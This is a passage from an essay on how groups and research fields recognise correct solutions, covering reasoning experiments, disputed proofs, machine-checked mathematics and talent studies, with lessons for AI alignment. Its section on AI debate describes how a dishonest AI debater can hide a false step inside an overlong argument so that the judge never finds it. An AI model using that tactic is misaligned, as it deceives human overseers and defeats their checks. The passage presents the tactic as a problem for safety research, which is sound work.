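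Of the 87 Swiss students in the analysis, 22% solved the puzzle alone and 63% solved it after discussing it in groups. Eleven of the 22 groups had at least one member with the right answer before the discussion, and all eleven adopted it. In five of them, one person convinced the other members, who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four, someone with a wrong answer had been more confident than those who were right. Three other groups found the answer although no member had it at the start. The analysis excludes one group that rejected a correct member's answer on the reasonable grounds that a widower might be neither married nor unmarried.

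In an online experiment by Trouche and colleagues, people responded to the logic of an argument without any sign of how confident its writer was. The researchers gave 185 people a short written argument against their own answer. Of the 166 who had been wrong, 65 switched to the right answer, and none of the 19 who had been right switched to the wrong one. When the researchers changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked, only one person in 26 was persuaded by it.

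Group members can accept a correct answer without understanding it. Of the 55 Swiss students whose groups ended up with the right answer, only 31 then solved two similar puzzles by themselves.

Argument also seems necessary for a surprising answer to spread. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. A researcher who publishes a conclusion but never argues with its critics is doing something closer to showing an answer than discussing it.

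### When the right member loses

Groups do worse on some puzzles even though the proof is easy. In one old example, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, but many people answer $10. Trouche and colleagues gave ten-year-olds a version about a stamp collector. Of the thirteen groups that had a member with the right answer, only eight adopted it. The children who were right could justify their answers, but they may have hesitated to contradict a confident classmate.

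Adults do this too. Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek (1997) had pairs solve easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson (2013) found that when only one person in a group has the right answer, that person often keeps quiet if they are not very confident. Better listening would not help in those cases, because the others never hear the answer.

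Other problems, such as rule induction, have no quick proof that an answer is correct. People see examples that fit a hidden rule and have to guess the rule. A single counterexample can refute a guess, but several wrong guesses may fit all the examples so far. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately. The groups were as good as the best of the four individuals at rejecting implausible guesses, but only as good as the second best at recognising correct ones.

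One would expect this pattern if a correct guess needs a second supporter before the group accepts it. Suppose each of four members has a 20% chance of finding the answer. At least one finds it 59% of the time, but at least two find it only 18% of the time. In the simple model with p and q, such a group would fail to recognise more than two thirds of the correct answers its members find. Much of alignment research is more like rule induction than the puzzle about Paul and Linda, since an experiment can refute a claim about how AI systems behave but rarely proves one.

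Discussion can make a group's answers worse when nobody in it has the necessary concepts. Iris Levin and Sara Druyan (1993) found that children did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. The problem depended on the difference between the speed of a moving point and the speed of a rotation, which most thirteen-year-olds have not encountered. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children with the wrong answer may have had the better arguments, given what the group knew. If alignment depends on a concept that nobody has yet, researchers could argue honestly and skilfully and still move further from the truth.

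People nevertheless tend to expect too little of discussion. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked several kinds of people, including managers and psychologists of reasoning, how well groups do on the Wason task. Every sample underestimated how much discussion improves performance, even after solving the puzzle in groups themselves. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, suggests that discussion helps most when people want the same outcome but disagree about how to reach it, which is roughly the situation in many alignment disputes.

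### Perelman and Mochizuki

These experiments last about an hour and use problems with known answers. Two famous proofs show what happens when experts have years to work but no known answer to check against.

Perelman's proof of Thurston's conjecture also settled the Poincaré conjecture, a special case posed in 1904. The Poincaré conjecture is that a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Perelman posted three papers in 2002 and 2003, totalling about 70 pages, and left out many details. He lectured on them at American universities in the spring of 2003 and answered specialists' questions. Three pairs of mathematicians then wrote full accounts, each hundreds of pages long. One pair, Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but could repair them with Perelman's methods.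 Specialists had accepted the proof by the summer of 2006.

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with a + b = c, where a and b share no prime factor. If d is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, then d is usually larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330. But for 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are only 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30 and c is about d^1.43. The conjecture is that for any exponent above 1, only finitely many such sums have c greater than d raised to that exponent.

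In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist in Kyoto, announced a proof of the abc conjecture based on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had spent years developing alone. According to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern*, pages of cryptic definitions led to very short proofs, which consisted of little more than the statement that the result followed from the definitions, and he refused to travel abroad to explain them. Within months, O'Neil (2012) objected in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that a proof which convinces only its author is not yet a proof. She thought it was Mochizuki's job to convince other mathematicians, who had no duty to work out what he meant.

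Many mathematicians trusted Mochizuki's reputation and assumed they only had to catch up with his work. The workshops they held in 2015 and 2016 did not spread an understanding of the theory, as *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) recounts. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with him, and came home convinced that it had a gap nobody could repair.

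Scholze and Stix object to a step called Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki's theory makes many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares sizes measured in different copies. This is like comparing prices in two currencies, which is useless if the exchange rate could be anything from 1 to 100. When Scholze and Stix tried to match the copies consistently, they found that the final inequality became too loose to prove anything. Mochizuki replied that they did not understand his work and had treated some objects as identical that his theory has to keep distinct.

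A journal whose chief editor was Mochizuki published the proof in 2021, although the other editors said that he took no part in the decision. Joshi, a mathematician in Arizona, thinks that the distinct structures Mochizuki needs do exist, but that the theorem Mochizuki relies on gives no usable way to produce them. Neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts Joshi's attempt to repair the proof. In August 2026, most of the field still considered the conjecture open, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*.

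Two years after Perelman and Mochizuki each announced a proof, an outsider would have found it hard to tell the two cases apart. Both men were respected specialists with little interest in publicity who had posted dense proofs online, and hardly anyone claimed to follow all of either one. The best clue was that several teams were independently rewriting Perelman's argument in their own words, while Mochizuki's supporters remained a small group around him. But this difference was partly due to the state of the two subjects, since many geometers already used Hamilton's method and so had most of the background they needed to read Perelman's proof.

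A small calculation shows why a failure to spread is hard to interpret. Suppose half of all such claims are correct, and experts still can't follow 80% of the wrong ones after several years. If they also can't follow 10% of the correct ones, a claim that nobody can follow has an 11% chance of being correct. If they can't follow 60% of the correct ones, the chance is 43%. Judging the claim therefore requires knowing how often correct ideas fail to get across, and people disagree about that in alignment.

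### What a machine can settle

A computer could in principle settle the dispute over Mochizuki's proof. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program checks every step against the rules of logic. Mathematicians turned to this kind of checking because human reviewers sometimes can't decide whether a proof is correct. Twelve referees were still only "99%" sure of a 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres after four years, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Thomas Hales, who co-wrote the proof, organised a machine check that took from 2003 to 2014.

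AI systems have made this work much faster. Anthropic's model Claude produced a checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned a five-year project to do the same, but Claude took 11 days, according to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

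But someone or something still has to write out every step, and nobody outside Mochizuki's circle knows how to write the disputed one. Project LANA, a Japanese group that aims to be neutral, has worked on verifying the theory by computer since 2023. In July 2026 its members reported that many of them could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. The papers do not explain clearly why two calculations of the same quantity are equivalent. The group has suspended judgement because it cannot tell whether the proof has a real gap or its members have not understood the theory deeply enough, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026).

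Mochizuki is also working on a Lean version with several colleagues. His progress report, *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), presents Lean as a way to communicate the theory as well as to verify it, and includes skeletal code for the disputed step. If he can complete the Lean version, the checker will accept or reject it regardless of what anyone thinks of his style. If nobody ever completes it, mathematicians will probably take that as evidence against him, and give it more weight as such translations become routine.

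The opposite situation arose in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He had found the proof with Claude, and at about 17 million lines of Lean it is far too long for anyone to check by reading, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran several independent checkers and certified the proof. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, considered the proof extremely likely to be correct but said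 that no human understood it yet.

So a field can recognise a solution without understanding it if a machine can check it, but this requires an exact statement of the problem. Buzzard's first question about any Lean proof is whether it proves the right statement. This was easy to answer for the Riemann Hypothesis, because the library already contained a one-line definition written by someone other than Alpöge. It was harder for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the flow of fluids. OpenAI's proof passed the checkers in 2026, but mathematicians still dispute whether it answers the original question. There is no agreed formal statement of what it means for an AI system to do what its makers intend, so a checker can help with parts of alignment but can't yet certify a whole solution.

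### Arguments too large to check

Scholze and Stix could at least point to the step they doubted. In *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe a worse problem in debates between two AI systems. The human judge can't check a long argument, so the debaters narrow their dispute to smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the judge can decide. If one debater makes a false argument, the other should be able to lead the judge to the flaw.

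Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can avoid being caught by building an argument with so many steps that neither side knows where the error is. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but each step looks 99.9% likely to be right. If each round narrows the argument to one of ten parts, she has to choose the right part three times in a row, so she has a one in a thousand chance of finding the false step by guessing.

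She can still object that such a long argument probably contains a mistake. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. But the same objection would apply to a correct argument of that length, and an honest debater may sometimes need such an argument. A judge who rejects all long arguments avoids this trick but also rejects some true conclusions.

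Debate researchers have since found partial answers. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have one debater break a claim into smaller claims and the other give each a probability. The first debater can then challenge a probability as too high or too low. They proved that an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than its opponent, if small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion much. An argument with 1,000 steps that fails if any one step is false usually does not meet this condition.

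Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about stories they had not read, while the debaters had read the stories and could quote from them. The judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. A single quotation can often expose a false claim about a story, so the experiment is good evidence that debate helps with demonstrable answers, but little evidence about very large arguments.

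### Facts that only one member has

In all these cases somebody has, or claims to have, the whole solution. If several researchers each have only a piece, the group also has to hear all the pieces before it can judge the result.

Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups combine what their members know in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose one of three candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones. Candidate B had four of each. When every member read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose A.

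In other groups, the experimenters divided the facts so that A looked worse to each member. For example, each person read two of A's good points and all four of its bad ones, but all four of B's good points and only one of its bad ones. Together the four members still had every fact, but only about 18% of these groups chose A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can identify the best choice only by combining what they know.

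One reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know. Somebody will mention it 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴) if all four know it, but only 30% of the time if one person does. Groups therefore spend most of their time on what everybody already knows, even if nobody is hiding anything.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned more of the unshared facts made better decisions. Talking through computers instead of face to face made no clear difference, so more channels of communication would probably not have been enough to solve the problem.

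Sharing all the facts does not fully solve the problem either, because people can misjudge them. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people the facts that one group member would have, let them form a preference, and then showed them all the facts. Many kept their mistaken first choice because they gave more weight to facts that supported it.

Hidden-profile experiments are good evidence that groups of ordinary people miss solutions they could reach by combining what their members know. Their relevance to alignment is less certain. The students worked with strangers for less than an hour and had no particular reason to care who won, while researchers have years and a strong interest in finding what they are missing. But each student's fact could be stated in a sentence, and a researcher may not know that she holds part of a solution.

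### Relays, Polymath and a chess match

Ought, a research non-profit, tested how far people can divide a problem without talking to each other. It wanted to know whether many short, separate pieces of thinking can add up to a long one, because some proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on this. In its relay experiments, one person worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, wrote notes and left. The next person read the notes, continued for ten minutes and passed the work on. Teams working this way solved some of the easier puzzles but struggled with harder ones.

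Reading time alone could explain much of this. Suppose a puzzle needs 60 minutes of new work. If each person spends four of their ten minutes reading the notes, ten people can finish it. If reading takes nine minutes, it takes 60 people. If the notes grow until reading takes all ten minutes, no number of people can finish it. A hard puzzle is also more likely to depend on a half-formed idea that the person who had it can't yet write down. A researcher who stays on a problem for years avoids most of these problems, so the relay, which tests divided work under severe conditions, is a poor model of an ordinary field.

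Mathematicians did much better when they could talk freely. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could prove a theorem together, and invited anyone to post even small or half-finished ideas. The theorem was about a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. If you mark a fixed share of the cells, say 1%, and the number of dimensions is large enough, the marked cells must contain a complete line. Mathematicians had proved this in 1991, but only indirectly, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

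In *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (2009), Gowers and Michael Nielsen report that 27 people produced a proof in 37 days, writing about 800 substantive comments. Participants successfully combined their partial ideas, correcting each other's mistakes and developing suggestions that the people who made them could not. But the problem was about as demonstrable, in Laughlin and Ellis's terms, as a research problem can be, because the participants knew from the start that the theorem was true, shared an exact language, and included Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medallists.

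A later Polymath project was very good at improving existing methods, but the two new methods it built on came from individuals. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer who had worked alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. A leading journal accepted his paper within about five weeks, so experts could recognise a clear proof despite his obscurity and isolation. The Polymath group then reduced the bound to 4,680. James Maynard, working independently, found a different method that reduced it to 600, and the group used his idea to reach 246.

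Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the World was a direct comparison between one exceptional mind and many lesser ones. More than 50,000 people voted over the internet on the moves against Kasparov, then world champion, with a day for each move. Four young players recommended moves, and one of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, collected analysis from the forum into a tree of possible continuations. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never worked so hard on a game.

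Krush's rating was more than 400 points below Kasparov's, a gap at which the weaker player can expect less than 10% of the points in ordinary games. The World therefore played far above the level of most of its members, and probably above that of its organiser. The team did well because strong players checked each other's analysis and voters usually followed it. Voting itself did not make the difference, since the average voter was a weak player. Late in the game, one of Krush's recommendations did not reach the website in time, and the voters chose a weaker move.

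The match partly supports both views. Good organisation turned thousands of mediocre players into a dangerous opponent, but the best individual still won. In chess, people can test a suggested move by playing through the replies, so the World could often tell good analysis from bad.

### Whether some groups are generally smarter

Some groups may be better at working together, whatever the task. Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for such a general ability in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, just as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the first of their two studies, a single factor accounted for about 43% of the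 variation between groups.

This factor correlated only weakly with the members' intelligence, at 0.15 with their average score and 0.19 with the highest score in the group. Groups scored higher on the factor when their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of eyes, and when everyone took a similar share of the speaking turns. If this holds for researchers, an alignment team could gain more from better conversation than from a cleverer member.

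Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found almost the opposite in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ explained around 80% of the differences in group performance, and equal turn-taking did not help. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), combining data from 22 studies and more than 1,300 groups. They again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did. Woolley and Thomas Malone, two of its five authors, had also worked on the original study, so agreement from an independent team would have been stronger evidence.

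Part of the disagreement may come from how studies form their groups. Randomly formed groups differ less in average ability than individuals differ in ability. If IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, the average IQ of three randomly chosen people has a standard deviation of about 8.7 (15/√3). Groups of students from one university vary even less. When groups differ so little, IQ can look unimportant even if raising everyone's IQ by 30 points would change the results greatly. Testing what enhancement would do requires comparing groups of average people with groups of exceptional people, on problems that average groups cannot solve.

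## How far ability and contact with colleagues predict discovery

A few long studies have followed exceptionally able teenagers into their careers and counted their discoveries. Others examine what happened to scientists when a war, a government or a sudden death separated them from their colleagues. The studies of contact provide better evidence because these separations often happened for reasons unrelated to the scientists' research, which makes them much closer to an experiment. Nobody can lower a scientist's reasoning ability to measure the effect, so studies of ability have to compare different people, who also differ in schooling, money and ambition.

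### Children tested at thirteen

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Ordinary school tests cannot separate the most able 13-year-olds, because they all get nearly everything right. So Stanley gave them the mathematics section of the SAT, which Americans normally take at 17 or 18 when they apply to university. Children in the top 1% for their age got very different scores on it.

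*Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, 2005) followed 1,975 of these children for 20 years. Even within the top 1%, those who scored higher at 13 were more likely to earn a doctorate, hold a patent or get tenure at a leading university.

In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow grouped 1,586 participants by highest degree and compared people within each group. Those who had scored higher as children were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication more than 25 years later. This suggests that the link between high scores and discovery isn't only due to high scorers getting into graduate school more often.

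In *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013), Harrison Kell, Lubinski and Benbow followed an even more select group of 320 people, whose scores before the age of 13 had put them in the top one in 10,000. By 38, 44% of them had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of American adults. These results contradict the belief that ability stops mattering above an IQ of about 120 and that motivation and luck decide the rest, at least for the kinds of success the psychologists counted.

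The main weakness is that a high score may have brought the children opportunities. They entered through talent searches, which their parents or teachers had to know about, and the project helped many of them skip grades and take university courses early. Patents are also a crude measure of discovery, since a patent for a better bottle cap counts as much as one for a new antibiotic.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

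*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) measured success in a single field by tracing the later careers of all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends up to six teenagers to the IMO, where they work alone on six very hard problems worth seven points each.

About 22% of the competitors earned a doctorate in mathematics. Among competitors from the same country, after adjusting for the year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievements better than points on the easier ones.

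Each extra point was also associated with a rise of 0.03 percentage points in the chance of winning a Fields Medal. The standard deviation of the scores was 11 points, so a competitor who scored one standard deviation higher had a chance about 0.33 percentage points higher. That increase is larger than the average competitor's chance of winning, which was about 0.2%.

Among people with doctorates in mathematics, an IMO gold medallist in the paper's sample was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of one of the ten leading doctoral programmes. But only 145 gold medallists in the sample had doctorates, and the full sample of competitors includes only about ten Fields Medallists, so two or three more or fewer would change the ratio considerably.

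Agarwal and Gaule give good reasons why the link between IMO scores and research success could have been weak. IMO problems have known solutions, and competitors work for a few hours without a library or anyone to talk to. Researchers have to choose their own questions and often invent the concepts they need. The scores predict research success despite these differences, which is fairly strong evidence that unaided reasoning ability matters in mathematics. But the scores also reflect training, and Agarwal and Gaule say they take no position on how much of this talent is innate.

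Arne Güllich, Michael Barth, David Hambrick and Brooke Macnamara seem to contradict these results in *Recent Discoveries on the Acquisition of the Highest Levels of Human Performance* (2025). They reviewed studies of scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players and concluded that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people. In chess, for example, nearly 90% of the world's top youth players and later top adult players were different people.

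Both findings can be true. Suppose that 100 gold medallists each have a 5% chance of a great discovery, and that 10,000 other mathematicians each have a 0.1% chance. Each medallist is then fifty times as likely to succeed as each of the others, but on average the medallists would make five discoveries and the others ten, so most of the great discoverers would never have won a medal. Early tests are therefore useful for finding people with an unusually high chance of success, but they don't justify turning everyone else away.

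### Selection and opportunity

Selection can hide the importance of ability, as it did in the experiments on groups of similar students. Suppose that ability and research output have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population, and that both follow a bell curve. Among the top 1% in ability, ability varies only about a third as much as it does in the whole population, and the correlation shrinks to about 0.18. The head of a laboratory may therefore see almost no connection between her researchers' test scores and their results, even if no one of average ability could do the work.

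Selection can reverse the connection between ability and discovery. If a department admits people who are either very able or very persistent, its less able members will tend to be the more persistent ones, and they may well publish more than their more able colleagues.

Opportunity, by contrast, usually makes ability look more important. A child with excellent teachers gets a higher score at 13 and later a place at a better university, so anyone who compares scores will attribute the effects of the teaching and the university to ability. The IMO data allow a rough check because Agarwal and Gaule could compare people from rich and poor countries who had equal scores. The last column of the table shows the loss associated with coming from a low-income country divided by the gain associated with one IMO point.

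| Outcome | One more IMO point | Coming from a low-income country | Equivalent loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | +1 percentage point | −16 percentage points | 16 |
| Publications | +2.6% | −34% | 13 |
| Citations | +4.3% | −56% | 13 |

Coming from a poor country is therefore associated with about as large a loss as scoring 13 to 16 points lower, which is more than a standard deviation. The gap appears at every level of talent in the sample, including the highest.

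Medallists from poorer countries were no more likely than those from rich ones to work in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs, so moves to those careers don't explain why more of them left mathematics. They may have needed a salary sooner, or lacked good universities nearby. Some may also have trained harder for the competition, in which case they had less ability than rich-country competitors with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule can't separate these explanations.

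They estimate that the whole group would have produced about 10% more publications and 17% more citations if everyone had done as well as competitors from rich countries. Probably more is lost among people who never reached the competition. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's population but won 64% of the gold medals, about ten times as many per person as the rest of the world. Yitang Zhang, who proved a theorem about gaps between primes, could not go to high school because of China's Cultural Revolution.

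If every country produced gold medallists at the rate rich countries do, there would be more than four times as many. This increase is far smaller than the factor of 110 in the earlier bell-curve example, where everyone's ability rose by one standard deviation, but it requires only schools, scholarships and talent searches. The estimate also supports Wentworth's view that alignment could find able people by recruiting differently.

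In the United States, the differences between families are even larger than those between countries in the IMO data. Agarwal and Gaule cite a 2019 study by Bell and colleagues, which found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. The gaps between countries are smaller partly because every IMO contestant had already overcome most of the obstacles.

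### A war between scientists

When the First World War began in 1914, scientists in Germany and its allies lost contact with those in Britain, France and later the United States. After the war, scientists on the winning side boycotted the Germans, keeping them out of most international conferences until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this break to measure how much scientists depend on each other's results.

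World War I cut scientists off from new research on the enemy side. Harvard's librarians stamped each journal on arrival, and the stamps show that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Citations to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations to work from home. Scientists kept citing the other side's prewar papers, which suggests that they had not seen the new ones rather than that they refused to cite an enemy.

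Iaria and colleagues then compared fields that had depended on the enemy's research with fields that had not. Before the war, work from Germany and its allies received 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research and 6% of American biologists'. After 1914, the biochemists' yearly output in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'.

Scientists who had relied on foreign papers in the top 1% by citations lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The effect on major discoveries was even larger. In a field as exposed as American biochemistry, a scientist's yearly chance of publishing work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly the entire prewar chance. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 234 nominees.

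The study's main weakness is that the war disrupted research in many other ways. When Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, many of whom were working on poison gas, they found similar results. They searched 6,500 obituaries to make sure that the exposed scientists had not died in unusual numbers. They also looked at the United States alone, where there was no fighting, and found the same decline.

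It is harder to explain why American fields that had relied on the enemy's best work did not recover until 1930, even though the boycott had ended in 1926 and by 1927 German journals were arriving almost as fast as before the war. The separation may have done lasting damage, for instance because students had chosen other topics in the meantime, but something else may also have held those fields back.

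### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, the government had dismissed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. The department at Göttingen lost more than half of its staff, while some other departments lost nobody.

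*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) compared doctoral students in the affected departments with students elsewhere. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated quickly, so they could not continue supervising. Waldinger measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations. A one-standard-deviation drop in quality reduced a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also reduced the student's lifetime citations by about six, when the average was about 11.

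These effects are large, but not all of them come from weaker teaching. An eminent supervisor also writes recommendations and introduces students to people who hire. A student who lost such a supervisor might have learned just as much and still failed to get a post. The effect on the dissertation is better evidence about understanding, because students publish their dissertations before most career advantages accumulate.

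In *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), the same economist studied the professors who stayed. He followed every physicist, chemist and mathematician at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. He did not find that professors who lost their best colleagues published less than those whose departments stayed intact, even when he counted only colleagues with the same specialism. The published article, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012), reports that even very eminent scientists had no measurable effect on the output of their departmental colleagues.

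Losing a coauthor of average quality, by contrast, reduced a physicist's output by about 13% and a chemist's by about 16.5% in the 2009 version. Output fell only for scientists who had published with the dismissed coauthor in the four years before the dismissal. Mathematicians wrote so few joint papers that Waldinger could not test the effect on them.

Most professors, then, seem to have depended on a few people, who often worked at other universities and kept in touch by letter. In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger suggests that students suffered more because they had no such network yet and relied on whoever was nearby.

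The result for local colleagues covers only the five years after the dismissals, which may be too short to show the loss of slow, informal help. It need not conflict with the cases of the laser and the sapphire, in which physicists had to be in the same room. Those physicists had travelled to meet someone with the exact skill they lacked, and a colleague in the next office rarely has that skill.

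### When a star dies

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang compared the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly before retirement with similar scientists whose collaborators lived. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. It fell most for those who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's, while physical distance made less difference. The agreement with Waldinger's result makes both more credible, because the two studies concern different sciences more than half a century apart.

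The most eminent scientists may not be the ones who help their colleagues most. In *Reconceptualizing Stars* (2012), Alexander Oettl measured immunologists' helpfulness by how often other scientists thanked them in papers for advice or comments. He then studied the coauthors of 149 immunologists who had died. The quality of the coauthors' work fell after the death of a very helpful scientist, but not after the death of one who was highly productive and unhelpful. The measure is imperfect because people also thank the powerful, and the study had few scientists in each group. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that a researcher's contribution to a field depends on sharing understanding as well as having it.

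Dominant figures can also hold back work by people outside their circle. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, extended the work on sudden deaths to 452 stars and looked at each star's whole subfield instead of only the coauthors. After a star's death, collaborators published less in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

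The stars had rarely used formal power, such as a journal editorship, to exclude outsiders. Outsiders seem mostly to have avoided challenging a leader on his own subject. After a star's death, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's former collaborators controlled journals or grants. The study can't show whether researchers in a subfield learned more than they would have if the star had lived, because nobody knows what the star would have done next.

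Alignment is a small field with a few prominent thinkers and funders, so the same thing could easily happen there. This is another reason to take Wentworth's plan for a separate community seriously.

### When colleagues arrive

Gaining colleagues doesn't always help, even if losing them does harm. Borjas and Doran found that after Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, Americans working on similar topics published less and produced fewer exceptional papers. Some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work roughly made up for the decline, so total output hardly grew.

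A fixed number of posts probably explains much of this. Iaria and colleagues cite the case as evidence that eminent scientists can harm others when universities and journals have no extra places. Borjas and Doran measured mathematicians' career outcomes. Mathematicians who lose their jobs stop publishing however much they have learned, so these results do not show that Americans learned nothing from the Russians.

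In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger found a much more positive effect from the arrival of chemists who had fled Nazi Germany. Patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from new people entering those fields, while inventors who already worked there did not become much more productive. American industry could employ the new chemists, whereas university mathematics in the 1990s had little room for more people. This suggests that able newcomers will add more to alignment research if funding and jobs grow with them.

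### Which contacts matter

Being near clever people seems to matter surprisingly little once a scientist is established. Scientists were harmed by losing supervisors, active collaborators, helpful critics and the people doing the best current research. Very few contacts can also be enough to pass on a new theory. During the First World War, Arthur Eddington in England learned of Einstein's general theory of relativity mainly through Willem de Sitter, an astronomer in the neutral Netherlands. Eddington then explained the theory to British scientists and helped organise the eclipse expeditions that tested it in 1919.

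Iaria and colleagues argue that physical access to papers is no longer the main obstacle. Anyone with a computer can read a new one within minutes, but it takes skill to find the few that matter among the millions that scientists publish each year. They think this skill is hard to develop without guidance from people who work at the frontier, and recommend visits, seminars and good doctoral programmes.

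Their example is a series of lectures that the physicist Niels Bohr gave at Göttingen in 1922, where he discussed his latest work with a very young Werner Heisenberg. In Waldinger's account, Heisenberg worked with Bohr in Copenhagen in 1926, and the two argued about quantum mechanics day and night. Early in 1927, while Bohr was on holiday, Heisenberg formulated the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the momentum of a particle. Heisenberg needed the arguments with Bohr to reach this result, and he may also have needed a few weeks to think alone.

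These findings suggest that putting alignment researchers in one large building would probably do little to improve transmission among those already established. Long apprenticeships for newcomers, close work in pairs, and rewards for helping others are much better supported.

### Whether ability and contact reinforce each other

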